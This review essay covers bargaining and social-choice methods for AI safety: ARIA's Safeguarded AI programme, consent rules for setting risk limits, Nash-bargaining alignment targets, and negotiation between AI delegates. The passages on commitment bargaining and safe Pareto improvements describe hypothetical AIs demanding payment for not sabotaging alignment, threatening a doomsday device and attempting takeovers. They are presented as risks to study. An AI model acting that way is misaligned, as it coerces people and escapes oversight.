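In early 2024, David Dalrymple published the thesis for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British Parliament created to fund ambitious research. The bargaining solver from Dalrymple's 2022 design became an open question for social scientists. There is no public sign that any of them had built one by late 2026.

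### Agreeing on a limit for risk

The 2022 design was for decisions that affect the whole planet, but the programme began with narrower tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning a clinical trial. In Dalrymple's thesis, a "gatekeeper" lets an AI system act only within limits that people have agreed on. One limit might cap the probability that the system injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

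Dalrymple saw a political danger in a method that makes AI systems obey any specification, because it works just as well for a specification that ignores the people it affects. He therefore wanted social scientists to design ways for stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and to make go/no-go decisions about each deployment, release or publication. They would also "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions" to help train AI systems with several objectives.

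The thesis treats the rivals in the global AI race separately. Dalrymple models their choice between using unconstrained AI and waiting for systems with safety guarantees. He argues that they could agree to wait if the safe route took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. In his example, people currently expect 30 years and 3%, and a successful programme changes these expectations to 13 years and 6%. Cooperation would then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player would gain by abandoning it alone. But this equilibrium doesn't determine how the players should divide the benefits, which is the problem Nash's bargaining solution addresses.

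### Six teams and £3.4 million

In October 2024, Dalrymple's call for proposals offered £3.4 million, less than 6% of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It listed five open problems: bargaining, public deliberation, the governance of AI systems, the governance of the organisations that develop them, and the fair distribution of the economic gains. The bargaining question was which rules could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences", and the call suggested multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to compute a solution.

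The call also covered how to elicit *societal risk curves*, which engineers use in aviation and nuclear energy. These curves show how often people will tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number. A town might accept a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of an accident that kills one person, but only a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills a thousand. Stakeholders have more to trade when they bargain over a curve than over a single limit, since one may care most about frequent small accidents and another about rare disasters.

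A team could succeed without building a solver. ARIA would judge the projects by whether they influenced the design and use of Safeguarded AI systems, and a mathematical theory, an algorithm, a legal procedure or a philosophical insight could all do that. ARIA's list of the funded teams has six projects:

- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads work on AI systems that follow the law.
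- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to build a research field around better formal models of society.
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studies how AI could help govern organisations that develop advanced AI.
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, work on verifying AI safety while preserving privacy.
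- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that come from public deliberation, and on the infrastructure for it.
- Markus Brill, listed under the University of Warwick, leads a project on combining people's safety preferences.

### Consent instead of a bargain

Brill's project is the closest to the original solver. His team's task is to elicit and combine stakeholders' views on acceptable risks and safety conditions for the gatekeeper. He works with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday in social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The programme has had ties to this field from the start. In *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, Heitzig (2024) told a mailing list of social choice researchers that the programme's thesis mentioned their field and that Dalrymple wanted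 to work with them.

In September 2026, three of the six members and three co-authors published *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), apparently the only paper so far that credits the ARIA project. It is about consent rather than bargaining. Each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones, and a rule then determines which options society consents to, from none to all of them. Someone else chooses among the options that pass.

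Dong and colleagues would reject an option if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. A majority vote addresses only the first reason. If 30% of people reject a plan, the vote doesn't show whether their objections are mild and scattered or come from a united group that considers the plan one of the worst possible.

To protect such groups, Dong and colleagues adapt Hervé Moulin's 1981 idea of letting a group block a share of the options equal to its share of the population. In their version, a group can block an option if none of its members approve of it and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options. For a group with 30% of the people, that share must be above 70%. This rule can still let through an option that hardly anyone approves of. Doubling everyone's blocking power would prevent that, but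 a 10% minority could then block a fifth of the options.

Their preferred rule, the *approval-weighted veto core*, makes the group's power depend on how many people approve of the option in question. A group can block an option that none of its members approve of if

(size of the group) / (number of people who approve of the option) > 1 − (share of options that the whole group prefers to it).

The table shows the share of options that a group can be sure of blocking, whatever everyone else does.

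| Group's share of the population | Proportional rule | Approval-weighted rule | Doubled power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Small groups get almost exactly their proportional share under the approval-weighted rule, and an option passes only if at least half the people approve of it.

Suppose ten towns consider ten plans for a dam that an AI will operate. Seven towns approve of one plan. The three towns downstream reject it and all prefer the same six other plans. The plan passes under a majority vote. It also passes under the proportional rule, because the three towns prefer only 60% of the plans to it and would need to prefer 70% to block it. The approval-weighted rule blocks the plan, because the ratio of towns that reject it to towns that approve it is 3/7, or about 0.43, which is more than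 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

However, the result depends on the list of plans. If somebody adds an eleventh plan that every town considers the worst, the downstream towns prefer only 6 of 11 plans to the one they oppose. The right-hand side of the inequality rises to 0.45, and the plan they oppose passes. This gives power to whoever writes the list. The rat experiment exposed the same weakness in bargaining among moral theories. A designer could reduce the problem by removing any plan that is worse for every town than another plan before the towns vote.

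The rule can also reject every plan. Suppose ten towns consider eleven plans. Nine towns approve of each of the first ten plans, but the remaining town, a different one for each plan, ranks it last and rejects it. No town approves of the eleventh. The approval-weighted rule blocks all eleven, although ten have 90% support. A Nash solver could return a lottery over those ten, and every town might accept a one-in-ten risk of its worst plan if the alternative were no dam.

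The consent rule needs much less information than a bargaining solver. Rankings and approvals are enough, so nobody has to put numbers on their preferences or estimate what each party would get without a deal. But the rule doesn't predict a policy's effects or choose a policy. It could serve as a filter, and a bargaining solver could then choose among the policies that pass. This is mathematically harder when the options form a continuous range, as policies do once the machine can randomise. Dong and colleagues note that the set of accepted options may then not be convex, even under the proportional rule, so a mixture of two accepted policies might not be acceptable. Nobody yet knows how to compute the whole set in such cases.

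### Tests on existing data

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including election surveys, priorities for kidney transplants and self-driving car dilemmas. The dataset closest to an AI specification has 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a majority vote passed at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. In 52, the proportional rule passed an answer that fewer than half the people approved of. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake, as is mathematically guaranteed.

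In 175 of the cases, there was at least one answer that everyone accepted. In at least 132 of those, the approval-weighted rule still passed answers that not everyone accepted. Adding a test that compares options in pairs fixes this, but in the kidney data the stricter rule left hardly any choice.

These results show that the differences between the rules matter in real data, but not how stakeholders would behave if an AI were going to act on their answers. The analysis uses existing datasets and assumes that everyone answers truthfully.

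A related paper, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), identifies points in the development of an AI system where the public could have a say, from permission to build it to its behaviour in use, and matches each to a known type of voting problem. It doesn't propose or test a particular mechanism. The paper probably isn't part of the project, since its acknowledgements list only Austrian funders and Boehmer is the only author who belongs to Brill's team.

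Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting numerical limits by a median, which would suit a gatekeeper. Suppose five towns propose limits of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 3% on the yearly risk of a flood. The median is 0.5%. The town that wants 3% can't change the median by claiming to want 10%, although that claim would raise the average from about 1% to 2.4%. But a median gives the two most cautious towns no protection, however badly a flood would hurt them. A good rule for safety limits would have to both resist exaggeration and protect minorities. Bachmann and colleagues add that they know of no method for choosing both what to measure and where to set the limits.

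### Why the programme changed course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop the programme's machine learning, but in November 2025 it announced that it had stopped the selection process. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the required capabilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA put the money into its tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead.

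The cancellation also removed part of the audience for the social scientists' work. The call had suggested that their theories could help define what the machine-learning organisation trained its AI to verify, and that the organisation could adopt their decision procedures in its bylaws. The organisation would also have trained the policies, so without it no part of the programme was responsible for finding a policy that balanced several stakeholders' objectives.

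ARIA then shifted the programme's applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat. Dalrymple's team had thought that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress proved them wrong. ARIA cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems such as electricity grids and let the existing projects finish. It has since committed £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

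Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him as director. ARIA said that contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same for the teams working on the toolkit, including the six social science teams, so their projects continued.

In the second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann says the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient also because she considers a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper less likely than before. The weaker prospect of consensus probably affects bargaining more than the faster progress of AI does, because governments have less use for a formal way to share control of an AI system if they are unlikely to build one together. Cybersecurity also gives stakeholders less to bargain over. Most users of a firewall want the same thing from it, whereas a grid operator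 may have to choose which region loses power first.

### What remains of the solver

The second thesis mentions bargaining in only part of one sentence. Ammann writes that the programme is interested in "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining stakeholders' preferences about acceptable risks and safety specifications. She adds that these should work with partial or uncertain information about the preferences, a condition the first thesis didn't mention. Her description of the social science work no longer includes go/no-go decisions or training AI systems with several objectives.

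The thesis has plans for tools to help people express their goals and assumptions, including when several parties each hold part of the relevant knowledge. It doesn't propose a formal preference model or a utility calculation for each stakeholder, a particular bargaining rule or a disagreement point. Ammann writes that the social science work will have succeeded if the specifications are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That standard is closer to Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes than to the written records of the 2022 design.

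New money for the solver seems unlikely before the programme ends in late 2027. In its 2024 call, ARIA promised another £1 million to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI on society, and expected to open that funding to applicants around late 2026. But Ammann says that the toolkit side is fully funded and that the remaining money is for applications. The only open call on ARIA's funding page is for cybersecurity.

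ARIA did not criticise bargaining in its stated reasons for the change. Nobody appears to have tried a bargaining solver, so there were no reports that one was too slow or that stakeholders had rejected its deals or gamed it. A small trial was feasible. One of the programme's application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A solver would also have needed two things that ARIA does not mention in its account of the project: a record of what drug makers, distributors and hospitals each wanted, and an estimate of how each would fare without an agreement.

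## Nash bargaining as an alignment target and negotiation by AI delegates, 2025 to 2026

The bargaining solver remained unbuilt, but others developed the idea behind it in two ways. One proposal makes something like the Nash solution the goal of advanced AI, with all of humanity as the stakeholders. Other researchers study AI systems that negotiate with one another, which would make a central solver unnecessary.

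### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 August, John (2025) addresses people who might like to align artificial general intelligence (AGI) with their own values. Some lack the power to do so, others think it would be wrong, and still others fear that if everyone tried, the race to build AGI first would destroy much of what they were fighting over. As a next-best option, he suggests aligning AGI with a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function".

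The post leaves the process open. In the comments, John said he favours something like Nash bargaining, in which everyone rates the possible outcomes from 1 to 10, all ratings count equally, and the AI picks the outcome whose ratings have the highest product. A reader asked what would happen if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature, and the rest cared about neither. John answered that the two groups could agree to spread nature without sentient animals, or to spread it and look after the animals.

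Whether they would agree depends on how much worse the compromise is for the larger group. Suppose there are 100 people in these proportions. The 49 rate untouched nature at 10, and the one objector rates it at 1. The objector rates nature with welfare measures at 9, and the other 50 people rate both plans the same. In a vote, the 49 win even if they would barely notice the welfare measures. If the AI adds up the ratings, the compromise wins when the 49 rate it above about 9.84. If it multiplies them, the threshold falls to about 9.56. The compromise can therefore win under multiplication with almost three times as large a loss to each of the 49, but a loss of half a point each is still too much.

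John likes Nash's rule, which multiplies people's ratings, mainly because it gives priority to people who are getting little. Raising someone's rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases it by only 11%. He doesn't insist on multiplying, and his post even equates ideal democracy with a form of utilitarianism, which normally adds ratings instead.

John would also like a single bargain over all of people's values, so that each side can concede what matters less to it, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's donation example. Someone who cares only about wild animals could then trade with someone who cares only about hedonium, a hypothetical material designed to produce as much pleasure as possible. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a related result. When two parties dividing a good discover that it has two separate dimensions, and they weight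 those dimensions differently, the Nash deal improves for both on average. If each cares about only one dimension, both payoffs double, from 1/2 to 1. If one party weights the dimensions 80% and 20% and the other does the reverse, a full trade would give each 0.8. John admits that a bargain over everything would be very hard to carry out.

His post also argues that compromise protects against a bad guess about what matters. If a few kinds of future are astronomically more valuable than the rest, a dictator may produce none of them, but a bargain among everybody will probably produce some. A commenter replied that someone who is confident in one moral view and cares only about the average result may prefer a small chance of complete control. Suppose each of 100 people has a 1% chance of becoming dictator, or could have 1% of the resources for certain. If value grows in proportion to resources,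 the averages are equal, and any gains from trade favour the bargain. But someone with a 5% chance of taking control would prefer to gamble unless trade made their share at least five times as valuable. The proposal most needs the agreement of people with a lot of power. John accepts that the gamble could be worthwhile for them, although they would risk a wasteful race and punishment if they lost.

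### Giving up the disagreement point

Nash's rule needs a fallback, which ratings from 1 to 10 don't specify. A commenter who had worked on a simulated moral parliament warned that the choice of fallback could decide the result. In his example, changing the fallback from the status quo to the worst possible future reversed the result.

John replied that he hadn't thought much about defaults in large problems and expected to have to sacrifice someone, or some desirable property, to make the calculation manageable. He cared more about giving priority to people who get little than about Nash's exact set-up, but he recognised that without the disagreement point, it would no longer be rational for everyone to take part.

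This is a large concession, because multiplying raw ratings amounts to giving everyone the same fallback, one point below the worst rating. The AI could therefore choose an outcome that Highland rates below having no deal. The scheme would then work like a government that counts everyone's wishes, and it would need a government's power to make people comply. That may be tolerable if some authority already controls the only AGI, but it doesn't give rival nations a reason to share one.

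Another commenter doubted that anybody would be able to choose such a target. He argued that AI companies sell models for a vast number of separate uses, and that customers would not want a model that kept interrupting its work to pursue a moral plan for the world. He pointed out that people already combine their preferences in fine detail by trading, and that redistributing wealth could give poorer people more say. On this view, AI could help mainly by making it easier for people to reach deals themselves. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* credits Seb Krier of Google DeepMind with a version of this idea, "Coasean bargaining at scale", but argues that he focuses too much on personal AI delegates. It says other tools could also help people coordinate, and many of the parts already exist.

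### Bargaining through commitments

In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. The paper models two agents that want the same resource. They might be dividing computing power among stakeholders, settling a lawsuit or writing the specification that will govern the behaviour of a successor they train together. In another example, AIs bargain over payment for their own work or for a promise not to sabotage alignment. The agents may therefore be serving their own interests, and the model leaves out the choices of their human developers.

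Alice and Bob can make *credible commitments*, which the other side can verify and trust. Each eventually commits to a program that decides what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. A program can take the other program into account. For example, Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

The moment when both agents know which program the other has chosen is called T. Before T, an agent can do three things:

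- commit to some limits on its program, such as never accepting less than 50%, or hand the remaining decisions to a successor
- open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments

Alice can benefit from closing a channel because Bob gains nothing by committing to a high demand that can't influence her. But Bob may be closing a channel too, and then neither will see the other's commitment in time.

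After T, the agents report their demands and their plans for a breakdown. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If they are incompatible, for example because Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob has locked in 70%, each agent takes its outside option, which might mean leaving the resource alone or starting a war.

Capable agents can end up in conflict even if both would prefer a deal. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60%, with a delay before the other can verify it. Some invented payoffs show why both might do this. Suppose Alice and Bob are two such AIs dividing 100. If both lock in a demand for 60, conflict leaves each with 10. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If neither does, each gets 50. If Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob will lock in, locking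 in is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 to her and waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48, so she locks in. If Bob reasons the same way, both end up with 10.

Both chose sensibly given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. DiGiovanni considers this possibility important and does not assume that the agents' beliefs about each other are accurate or that their strategies form an equilibrium. Making the 60% demand conditional may not help either, because an AI known to back down when demands clash gives the other a reason to demand more.

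The AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance to follow Nash's rule, but they would first have to agree that it was the right rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* warns that AIs trained separately may follow incompatible norms for choosing among deals, much as governments disagree about what is fair in climate policy. In the earlier example with fallbacks of 2 and 1, Coastland's AI might insist on its 6.8 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and Highland's on its 5.5 under the Nash rule. Each demand would be fair under a respected theory, but together they would exceed the available total by 0.3, so both nations would get only their fallbacks.

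### Who computes the deal and who can check it

John's proposal, like davidad's centralised solver, uses one process to calculate the result for everybody. If the ratings are public, anyone can repeat the multiplication. Checking whether the AI considered the right outcomes or predicted them correctly is much harder, and nobody can tell from a rating whether it is honest.

When delegates negotiate a deal, no one has to collect all the preferences in one place, but each party depends on its own delegate's skill. Nash assumed equally skilled bargainers, and a central solver gives nobody an advantage for haggling well. The AI company Anthropic tested what happens when skill differs in *Project Deal* (2026). It interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let AI agents trade the employees' belongings without their approval. In the version whose deals the employees carried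 out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran two versions in which it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

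The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods, and some may have cared little about a few dollars. Still, people can inspect a used bicycle and compare its price with others, while a government whose delegate had negotiated part of a successor's specification would find it much harder to notice that it could have got better terms. Telling a weak delegate to be tougher may not help, because aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for what people had asked for.

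Delegates also need to know what their principals want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for people after chatting with each person for about five minutes. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants, a difficulty that a central solver would also have.

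*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks. They reached agreements easily but struggled to reach fair ones that wasted no potential gains. With the largest possible total gain set to 1, a good deal needed a Nash product of at least 0.20, out of a maximum of 0.25. Even a split of about 28:72 would pass if no gains were wasted, so the standard was not strict. The models were better at spotting traps. When a scripted buyer offered the full price but hid an extreme clause in the contract, such as a century of refunds, both models tested as sellers consistently refused. The researchers haven't yet tested attackers that adapt.

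A single AI can also simulate the whole negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, and to simulate what rational negotiators would accept. This is quick enough for everyday decisions. But the people concerned don't report their wishes or send delegates, so they can check the result only if someone shows it to them afterwards.

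### When someone refuses

Under deep democracy, the AI has already taken everyone into account, so it can proceed even if someone rejects the outcome. But if an AI delegate refuses a deal, the negotiation ends, and the result may be worse for everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore works on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

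In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of their successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With a *renegotiation program*, each makes the same demand, but if the talks fail and both have such programs, they drop the device and each attempts a takeover instead. Neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness. This outcome is better for both AIs, but the attempted takeovers might still endanger people.

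*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a stronger 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues. If agents are sufficiently transparent to each other and all adopt certain strategies, each gets at least as much as in the trade it likes least. In the dispute over 6.8 and 5.5, Coastland would get at least 4 instead of 2, and Highland at least 2 instead of 1.

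The agents must also want to join. An AI that expects to lose less if bargaining breaks down may demand more, just as an insured driver may take more risks, and its rival would then have reason to stay out. The 2024 result relies on assumptions about what agents believe their rivals will do, and DiGiovanni lists these assumptions among the open questions. He expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default but worries that an early system or its developers might make a crude commitment that rules these methods out.

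### A simulation with 20 stakeholders

*Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) uses a small simulation to compare four negotiation protocols. Over 150 rounds, 20 simulated stakeholders negotiate three settings for an AI system: how much disparity to allow, how heavily to weigh harm, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The paper proposes a hybrid protocol, Median-then-Nash, which uses medians to set the scope of the negotiation before Nash bargaining begins.

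The hybrid produced an agreement in every round, while a rule that required unanimity never did. The stakeholders' total satisfaction was about 60% higher under the hybrid (4.06) than under Nash bargaining alone (2.54). That comparison is somewhat unfair to Nash's rule, which isn't designed to maximize the total. The paper also measures only stakeholders' satisfaction with the settings they negotiated, so it doesn't show whether the resulting AI would treat anyone more fairly.

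The simulation provides even less evidence about superintelligent systems. Three settings are far simpler than a policy covering every possible history, and the hard part of the larger problem is predicting what each policy would do. The simulation also doesn't test what happens when a stakeholder can build a rival system, or when an AI negotiates better than the people who must approve the result. The failure of unanimity is a useful warning for designs that give every party a veto, but it depends on how stubborn the researchers made the simulated stakeholders.
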